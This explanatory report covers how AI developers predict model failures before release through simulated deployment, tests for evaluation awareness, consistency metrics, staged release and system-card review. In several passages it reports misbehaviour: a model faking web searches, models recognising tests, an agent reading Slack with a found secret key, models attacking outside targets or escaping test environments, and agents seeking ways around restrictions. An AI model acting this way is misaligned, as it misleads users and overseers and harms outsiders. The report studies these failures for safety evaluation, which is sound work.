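Common faults dominate this average. The simulation's large gain on tool results almost exactly offset its large loss on invented facts. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, accounts for nearly 90% of the net shortfall. The simulation predicted that this fault would become rarer, but it became three times as common, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

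The simulation beat the no-change assumption on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. But a developer learns only after release which faults changed that much. Until then, it would be sensible to investigate any large predicted rise and to be more skeptical of a large predicted fall. In two of the worst errors, on calculator hacking and invented facts, the simulation predicted a fall and the rate rose.

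The simulation estimated rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 content categories. Its average advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, however, Williams and colleagues found and corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. They therefore say this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

The audit for new faults has been properly tested only once. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found in retrospect that its audit would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the team concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That conclusion assumes the audit detects any fault that appears ten or more times in 700,000 conversations, and one past success is weak evidence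 that it does.

### Why the predictions missed

A prediction can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations:

- When GPT-5.4 replays its own real conversations, the traffic is the same, so any difference from its real failure rate comes from the environment.
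- When GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations as well, the model and the environment stay the same, so any difference between the two replays comes from the traffic.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the real product's, a problem it has since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a test environment, but they can't control what people will ask. However, the GPT-5 releases came only months apart, and changes in traffic could matter much more for a model that attracts new kinds of user.

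Failure rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical fault, this variation was larger than the change between models, but for the faults that varied most, the change of model mattered more. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. The team sampled conversations from long periods, including more than seven weeks for GPT-5.2, and now thinks the most recent conversations might have worked better.

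Changes in how people use a model can also distort comparisons of complaints before and after a launch. If students return to school the week a new model launches, it may appear to differ from its predecessor more than it does. Giving both models the same conversations avoids this problem.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer before release than it is afterwards. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

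Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Automatic monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
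| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The simulated conversations closely resembled the real ones. The separate copy classified 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. The standard tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. They were mostly recognizable by their format, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests largely came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

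The scenario of the hurried parent writing in Polish is less likely to look like a test than a neat multiple-choice question, but it may still look artificial in ways that the planner who wrote it doesn't notice.

In this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, but a new model has to continue conversations that another model started. The new model might find something odd about the earlier replies, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would make it suspicious.

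### Simulating tools for coding agents

An agent that edits files and sends network requests is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it needs working tools to do its job. If those tools act on live systems, the new model could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and supplied the simulator with:

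- the original conversation, so that an identical command gets an identical response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a database of past commands and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

As a check on realism, a judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time without these aids, but 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots, and an experienced programmer might notice differences that the judge missed. Some better evidence came from having GPT-5.4 replay its own past tasks, where it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

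Deployers can test a model with simulated tools even if they have no conversations from a predecessor. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how developers at the digital bank Nubank test customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. Tools that depend on stored data return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to interpret tool calls. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. Nubank uses these tests to screen candidate agents but still relies on live evaluation to decide which to deploy. The pharmacy chain could simulate responses from its product database in the same way.

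### Later use in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has since put simulation results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. These cards show the method in regular use, and also how easily a developer can lose the ability to check its predictions.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 56 per 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would potentially violate the harassment policy. It described the method as experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer check the GPT-5.5 predictions fairly, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The harassment prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, yet OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models on harassment. Most of the drop presumably came from changes in the method or the traffic.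 A developer that improves its simulation should therefore keep the old version running until it has checked the old predictions.

In the July card, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel out. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The simulation and the difficult prompts disagreed about the new model in two categories:

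| Category | Difficult prompts | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Pass rate almost unchanged, 94.4% to 94.8% | Violations up by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies |
| Gore | Pass rate down from 80.0% to 70.8% | No significant change |

Both results could be correct, because the difficult prompts show how a model handles hard cases and the simulation shows how often it fails in ordinary use. The 40% rise could also be a false alarm. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance.

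In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one of the 34 cases, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without permission. Unlike a rate alone, examples like this show engineers what to fix.

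The simulation was less convincing for Astra than for GPT-5.5. The judge model picked the simulated version as real 42.6% of the time, down from 47.5%. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap may reflect how Astra reasons in general. Metagaming was almost equally common in real and simulated use. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's text expressed suspicion of being evaluated, but this filter misses any suspicion that is left unstated.

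Some of that suspicion has ordinary causes, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing unexpectedly. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* noted that models start to mention tests when these things happen, in real use as well as in simulations.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator or a new company has no archive of private conversations but could use the public WildChat collection instead. It contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, and the users agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

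Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used the WildChat results to predict which of two models would misbehave less in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider can therefore use WildChat to learn which faults are common and which are rare, but it isn't reliable enough for deciding between two similar models.

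*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that public chat data was worst at predicting faults connected with tools and longer tasks. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for these faults than for others. The exact figure matters little, because ratios can become enormous when a fault hardly appears in one of the data sets, but a second measure also showed significantly worse predictions. WildChat predates most agents, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages. About 3% were a single greeting.

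Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment faults only from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader who sees only a confident answer has little way of knowing that the model had doubts.

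Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings mostly reflect common problems such as false statements and poor judgement about when to refuse. A less cautious explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks. They repeated the WildChat ranking with a different judge and got nearly the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model, so it could share any bias towards the company's products.

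### What past conversations leave out

The main study excluded business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, as well as users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample would therefore miss the pharmacy chain's assistant, which uses the API, and a parent who uploaded a photograph of the medicine label. People who choose temporary chats may well ask more sensitive questions, so excluding them could make the sample look safer than real use.

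Some of these exclusions protect privacy. OpenAI also removed identifying details automatically before the tests and published only aggregate results. Removing these details can distort the results. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that it was causing responses to be wrongly flagged for invented facts, perhaps because a model that fills in a missing name appears to have made it up.

The method also depends on its graders. If a grader can't recognise a fault, both the prediction and the check after release will miss it, so comparing the two won't reveal it. For several kinds of deception, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so grading for these kinds of deception may become less reliable.

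This kind of testing mostly can't measure the risk of rare catastrophes. OpenAI doesn't expect its approach to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even after a million conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as importance sampling does, and Jones and colleagues' forecasting method could also help. Both need some conversations that come close to a catastrophe.

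Ordinary traffic can miss behaviour that appears in rare situations. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in simulated settings where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of the 499 runs in which the instructions didn't mention internet access, including by submitting malicious code to software projects. It often considered that the setting might be fake, so the rate in real settings could be lower. The institute found this behaviour by deliberately building a situation that a sample of everyday office coding would rarely contain.

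OpenAI staff ran all the prediction checks described here on OpenAI models, and no other developer appears to have published a comparable check. Williams and colleagues have asked other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Until some do, it is unclear whether WildChat, which consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, is as useful for predicting the behaviour of other companies' models.

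Old conversations also contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. Early internal use can also supply better material for the simulation. For GPT-5.5's coding tests, OpenAI took some of the starting points from employees' work with a near-final version of the model.

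## Evaluating systems that are not fixed tools

The maker of a program that reads handwritten prescriptions can test it once and rely on the result for a long time. The program has a stated purpose, it changes only when the maker issues a new version, and it gives the same answer each time it reads the same prescription. If its error rate was 1% in March, it will be about 1% in October, as long as the handwriting is similar.

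A general-purpose model is much less settled than a fixed tool. Deployers configure it in different ways, and its developer may replace it within months. Users learn to get more out of it. When it works as an agent, it can take hundreds of steps that no person has approved. Replaying past conversations measures one version in one setting, so a planner also needs to know how well the result will apply to other versions and settings.

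### What changes after the test

If the pharmacy chain lets its assistant issue refunds, it has a new system, even though the model is the same. OpenAI has published a small comparison of a system before and after such a change. After adding a monitor that can pause its long-running model, the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved during staff use. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

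A developer's update can improve one behaviour and worsen another. For example, GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation less often than GPT-5.2 but misreported tool results more often. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University warned that a model with higher benchmark accuracy may be no more consistent than its predecessor, or even less consistent.

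Users also change, even when the software doesn't. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. The experienced users may have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic also compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as corporate valuation, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. The gap was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

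Anthropic suggests that people may be learning by doing, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 65%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group leaves within six months, the average among those who remain is 71.7%, even though nobody has improved. Following the same people over time would show whether they improve. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and it may have applied a lower standard than the users would.

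Testers who write prompts like a customer in their first week will probably underestimate what practised users, whether accountants or fraudsters, can get from a model. Testers can also overestimate what less practised users will get, because they are practised themselves and a parent with a sick child may not be.

An agent's mistakes can build on each other. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. This is a crude estimate, since errors aren't independent and agents correct some of them. Long runs also bring out behaviour that short tests miss. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but its long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Some sequences of actions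 were unacceptable even though each step looked harmless, so the company's new monitor examines the whole sequence.

### Testing a range of configurations

Evaluators should test more than one configuration. Say the pharmacy assistant has four tools that the chain can switch on or off, three settings for how long the model reasons, and optional memory:

2⁴ × 3 × 2 = 96 configurations

The chain could start with the configuration most customers will get, then change one setting at a time. That adds four tests for the tools, two for reasoning and one for memory. With one more test of the most permissive configuration, the total is nine. This plan will catch most faults that come from a single setting, but it can miss faults that need a particular combination of settings. The test report should list the nine configurations, so that a product manager who later wants a tenth knows it is untested.

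A model's settings can matter enough to treat each configuration as a separate model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study behind the comment to NIST, counts GPT-5.2 with different amounts of reasoning as three of its 14 models.

For each configuration, evaluators should report typical performance and elicited best performance separately. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a harmful hacking task on each attempt. Someone who can make ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and someone who can make a hundred has a 99.4% chance. An official who has to judge the danger needs the chance of success over repeated attempts, because the 5% alone would be badly misleading. A security firm that wants to know how often the model will do a legitimate version of the job needs the single-attempt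 rate.

The best figure also reflects only what the testers achieved. Users may find better instructions or connect better tools after release, so a developer should date the figure and be ready to raise it.

### Scoring the path as well as the result

An agent can reach the right result in a dangerous way. If it pays a refund before checking the customer's identity, it has failed even if the customer turns out to be genuine.

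How testers should score an agent's path depends on how much freedom the agent has. For an agent with a set procedure, Singapore AISI recommends checking that it called the right tools in the right order. That check could wrongly fail a more open-ended agent that reached the goal by another route. For such an agent, testers should check milestones and the final state of the system, for example whether a file now has the right contents. They can also give partial credit for each phase the agent completes, which shows where it fails on long tasks.

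Singapore AISI recommends fixing faults that are unacceptable however good the average score is, and testing again until they no longer occur. When there is no obvious limit on what is acceptable, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version or with people doing the same work.

### Measuring consistency over repeated runs

Two agents can have the same success rate and be very different to work with. In this invented example, agent A always fails the same 30% of tasks, while agent B has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task:

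| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a single run | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 70% | 16.8% |

Researchers call the measure in the second row pass@k and the one in the third row pass^k, where *k* is the number of runs. An employer can give the difficult 30% of agent A's jobs to a person, but nobody knows in advance which of agent B's jobs to check.

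Rabanser and colleagues ran tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, five times each. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They also reworded each task five times and, in separate runs, made tools and connections fail with a probability of 20%.

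The models' accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their overall reliability, which combined consistency, resistance to disturbance and well-judged confidence, improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs but not others, and small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

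The agents usually chose similar actions each time but took them in a different order. To measure consistency of order, the study counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an agent looks up an order, checks the customer's identity and pays the refund in one run, but swaps the first two steps in another. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, so the consistency of order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, even though both runs contain the same actions. This difference is harmless, but paying the refund first would not be.

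Rewording a request often hurt performance more than a broken tool did. A customer who writes "please end my plan" may get worse service than one who asks to cancel a subscription. To measure the effect of rewording, the team divided accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The pharmacy chain could easily collect rewordings for its own test by asking ten customers to phrase the same cold-remedy question in their own words.

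The study's published formula for outcome consistency gives a task full marks if all five runs have the same outcome, even if all five fail, and gives every mixed result the same low score. An agent that succeeds four times out of five therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds twice. Evaluators should publish the number of successes on each task as well as the summary score.

Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall average because a good average could hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. High-severity violations were rare among the newest models, but 26 tasks are too few to show how rare they would be among millions of customers.

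These results come from two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each, and none of the models is more recent than 2025. They are better evidence for repeating tests than for the reliability of any model now on sale. The researchers also anticipate the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. This is true of a nearly perfect model, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task will succeed five times in a row about 95% of the time. Repeated runs are therefore most useful on tasks that a model solves only some of the time. The required consistency also depends on who checks the work. A 90% success rate may be fine for an assistant that drafts replies for a pharmacist to review, but it would be unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds unattended.

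### How other fields approve things that change

Medical regulators have had to decide how much a product can change before it needs a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device for its *intended use*, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans. Since 2022, US law has also let the maker submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain the software for a new brand of scanner, as long as the new version still finds a set share of strokes. The EU's AI Act makes a similar allowance for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale.

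Model developers could adopt the change plan with few alterations. Before an update, a developer would commit to a set of tests, the results it would accept and what it would do if the new version fell short. The concept of intended use is much harder to adopt, because a developer that sells its model for almost any purpose would have to define the intended use so broadly that no new use could fall outside the approval. A change plan also has to list changes in advance, but a new generation of models may have abilities that nobody listed.

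Engineers set a different kind of limit for self-driving cars, called an *operational design domain*, which specifies the conditions in which the car can drive itself. A taxi service might cover certain streets of one city but not operate in heavy snow. Outside the domain, the car has to stop safely or hand over to a person. The company can widen the domain as evidence accumulates.

Permissions can give an AI agent a similar boundary. If the pharmacy chain limits refunds to £20, ordinary software can block a £21 refund whatever the model outputs. A limit based on meaning or purpose is much less dependable, because a chat assistant can't reliably tell, for example, whether the person asking about a fatal dose is a nurse.

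Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and crashes are hard to miss. Even so, testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, flight tests would have to run for three billion hours without a catastrophe to demonstrate that rate. Aircraft engineers instead analyse how each component can fail and how the failures combine, but nobody can yet analyse a language model this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes structured, evidence-based safety arguments as a goal. The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of those used in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

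A general-purpose model is in some ways more like a newly qualified doctor than like a scanner or a car. Nobody lists every patient a doctor may see. Examiners test a sample of the doctor's knowledge, senior colleagues supervise the doctor's early practice, and a licensing body can later restrict or withdraw the licence. Testing a model on selected use cases and then releasing it to a few users is a similar approach.

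But the sample is more informative for a person than for a model. A doctor who warns patients about a dangerous remedy in German will give the same warning in any other language they speak, whereas the Apertus models did not consistently give it in Serbian. Patients also depend on doctors to recognise when a case is beyond them. In the reliability study, newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA most had become worse at identifying which of their own answers were wrong. A model's bad habit also affects everyone who uses it, while a doctor's affects only that doctor's patients. Finally, an update in effect replaces the licensed model with a different one.

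The pharmacy chain could still borrow from each field by setting hard limits on what its assistant can do, agreeing in advance how to test updates, and having pharmacists check the assistant's early work.

### Releasing a model in stages

For a new model, supervised practice usually begins inside the company that made it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the path from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage:

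| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Wide use by people and organisations | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, investigation afterwards |

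During research, OpenAI relies on isolating its models because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that testing an agent can affect outsiders who never agreed to take part. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, and also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute said in October that no harm had resulted. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during evaluations. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. A test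 plan for an agent therefore needs its own risk assessment, covering who outside the test could be hurt, who is monitoring the agent and who can stop it.

Evaluators need to be able to stop a test quickly as well as notice when something is wrong. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Before a test begins, evaluators should practise stopping it and time how long that takes.

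Staff use is a model's first real deployment. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before this stage, the company tests for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of employees' coding work. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

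If staff use counts as deployment, developers need to finish the relevant tests before it starts, but they haven't always done so. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said it completed its external safety tests only after broad staff use. Another said it completed external tests for situational awareness, scheming and hacking ability before such use.

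Employees are also unusual users. Most know the technology well and few are trying to commit fraud, so they are more likely to find faults in coding than in advice to a worried parent. Suppose they hold 5,000 conversations without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate in their kind of use is probably below 0.06%. With a million conversations, that could still mean 600 serious failures a day if the public has that many conversations daily, and the public's failure rate may be higher. Staff use is therefore good evidence for expanding access to a somewhat larger and more varied group, but not to everyone at once.

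Between staff use and general release, developers can offer a model to vetted customers. OpenAI offers some of its strongest cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to approved users. For general release, it adds safety tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, with outside testing for the most capable models. It also reviews warnings from the period of staff use. After release, its investigators can look for misuse spread across several accounts, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss.

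The pharmacy chain can do the same on a smaller scale. Its pharmacists could use the assistant behind the counter for a month before the chain offers it to customers of one shop, and then to everyone on its website. The pharmacists will recognise a wrong answer about paracetamol, but they won't ask the question as a parent would, so the single-shop trial still matters.

### When to test again

Planners should decide before release which events will require new tests, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to wait. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

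Those triggers cover the developer's changes better than changes in users or their surroundings. A fuller list for the pharmacy chain might look like this:

| Event | Example | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retires the old one | The full test set, under the chain's own instructions |
| New tool or permission | The assistant can now issue refunds | Tests of refunds, and of older uses that might trigger one by mistake |
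| New group of users | The website adds a Serbian version | Health scenarios written by Serbian speakers |
| New technique among users | A forum shares wording that gets past the filter | Attempts to break the safeguards |
| Serious failure or near miss | A pharmacist catches a dangerous answer | That case and many variations of it |
| Change in a connected system | A supplier changes the format of its labels | Every scenario that uses labels |
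| Passage of time | Six months without any of these events | A sample from each part of the test set |

The last two rows are easy to neglect because nobody at the chain has changed anything. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals because the databases, documents and connections to other software around an agent keep changing.

For small changes, the chain can use a *regression set*, a fixed group of tests rerun to check that nothing has broken. Singapore AISI recommends preparing these tests before deployment, along with a schedule for reassessment. A small set will catch only large problems. If a new version doubles the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%, a set of 200 scenarios would produce about eight errors instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting that change reliably would take around 1,100 scenarios for each version. The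 chain might run the 200 after every change to its instructions and save the larger set for a new model.

The deployer can run neither if it doesn't know that something has changed. A deployer that rents a model should therefore ask for a fixed version and for notice before the developer alters or retires it. The notice should give the deployer enough time to run the full test set and, if the new version fails, to find another model.

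## Checking whether the choice of use cases was sound

A developer can run every test well and still have tested the wrong uses. This won't show up in the scores, because untested uses have none. So someone has to review the choice of uses before release, and again once people have used the model for a few months.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Before release, the reviewer should ask for four things. The pharmacy chain's answers here are invented:

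| Request | A good answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate list | 40 uses, with the source of each | Only the 12 uses that the chain tested |
| The weights | Last year's calls for each use, and a pharmacist's severity ratings | "We chose the important ones" |
| The exclusions, with reasons | "Repeat prescriptions: the assistant can't open patient records" | No reasons, or "hard to grade" for half the list |
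| The result that would have blocked the launch | "More than 2 missed overdoses in 300 tests" | No limit |

Each answer needs a date, because a planner who has seen the results can easily set a limit that the model already meets. The reviewer can also change the weights a little and check whether the selection of uses changes. If doubling one severity rating would bring three excluded uses into the plan, the planner should explain where that rating came from.

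After release, the reviewer compares the tested uses with actual use and with incidents. Suppose the chain's 12 tested uses make up 70% of conversations in the first three months, and pharmacists find 20 serious wrong answers, 11 in tested uses and 9 in untested ones. Serious errors are almost twice as common per conversation in the untested uses. But even if untested uses were no riskier than tested ones, nine or more of the 20 errors would fall there by chance about one time in nine. The reviewer should therefore read the nine cases before concluding that the plan was unsound.

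The right correction depends on what the planner did with the use where the incident happened:

- **The use was never on the candidate list.** The planner needs another source of candidates.
- **The planner listed it and left it out.** The weight or the reason for exclusion was probably wrong, unless the budget simply ran out first.
- **The model passed a test of it.** The scenario or the test environment differed too much from real use.

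A planner who can test only 12 of 40 use cases will see some incidents in the other 28, even after choosing well. It is fairer to judge the choice by what the planner could have known at the time than by the incidents that followed. Incident counts miss errors that nobody noticed, so the reviewer should also read a random sample of conversations from the untested use cases.

### The newest system cards

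Outsiders usually have to review a developer's choice of use cases from its system cards. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one in September 2026 and another in November. OpenAI's September card covers GPT-6 Astra, and its November card is the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic's September card, *System Card* (2026), covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Its November card covers version 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through that card section by section.

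| Item | OpenAI, September and November | Anthropic, September and November |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday uses | Health questions, long conversations about mental health, use by teenagers, factual questions, coding, office and browser work | User wellbeing, bias and integrity, requests that break the usage policy |
| Severe risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological threats, cyberattacks, AI autonomy, misalignment |
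| Conduct of agents | Getting round restrictions, unauthorised purchases, leaking data | Influence campaigns, hidden instructions in web pages and files, escaping from test environments |
| Outside testers | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | UK AISI, METR |
| Reasons for the choice | Given for several tests that it dropped or replaced | Given in its policy for the catastrophic risks |
| Result that would have changed the decision | Named risk levels, with the tests that informed them listed separately | Named thresholds, but no score for the biological one, according to Mowshowitz |

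OpenAI gives good reasons for retiring tests. It dropped two tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models nearly always passed them. It also recommends a newer health test, HealthBench Professional, over the original HealthBench, on which the best models are approaching the highest meaningful score. Gains on the newer test also better predicted gains on other tests that OpenAI had set aside. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it tests safety at its models' lowest reasoning settings because most use happens at those settings. This reason is useful to a reviewer because anyone with usage data can check it.

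The September card is less informative about fields that OpenAI left out. Health is the only kind of everyday advice with its own section, although "practical guidance" of all kinds makes up more than a quarter of ChatGPT requests. Legal or financial mistakes could still appear in a broader test that replays conversations where users had reported a factual error. But users report only the errors they recognise, so this test will tend to miss those they believe, such as a wrong answer about paracetamol that a parent trusts.

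OpenAI discloses one gap that a reviewer should follow up. During internal testing, it noticed agents that worked for the same user communicating with one another in Codex, but none of the card's measurements of communication between agents covers this behaviour. OpenAI says it is still developing tests for it, which explains the gap but doesn't make the behaviour less likely after release.

The November card divides its tests of severe risks more helpfully. For each risk, it separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assign a risk level from "additional informational assessments", so a reviewer can see from the headings which tests could have changed the classification. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and that the smaller model, Sol, did not reach it. OpenAI also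 introduced alignment tests for its own staff's use of Astra. These tests can block a model, but OpenAI's description gives no pass mark.

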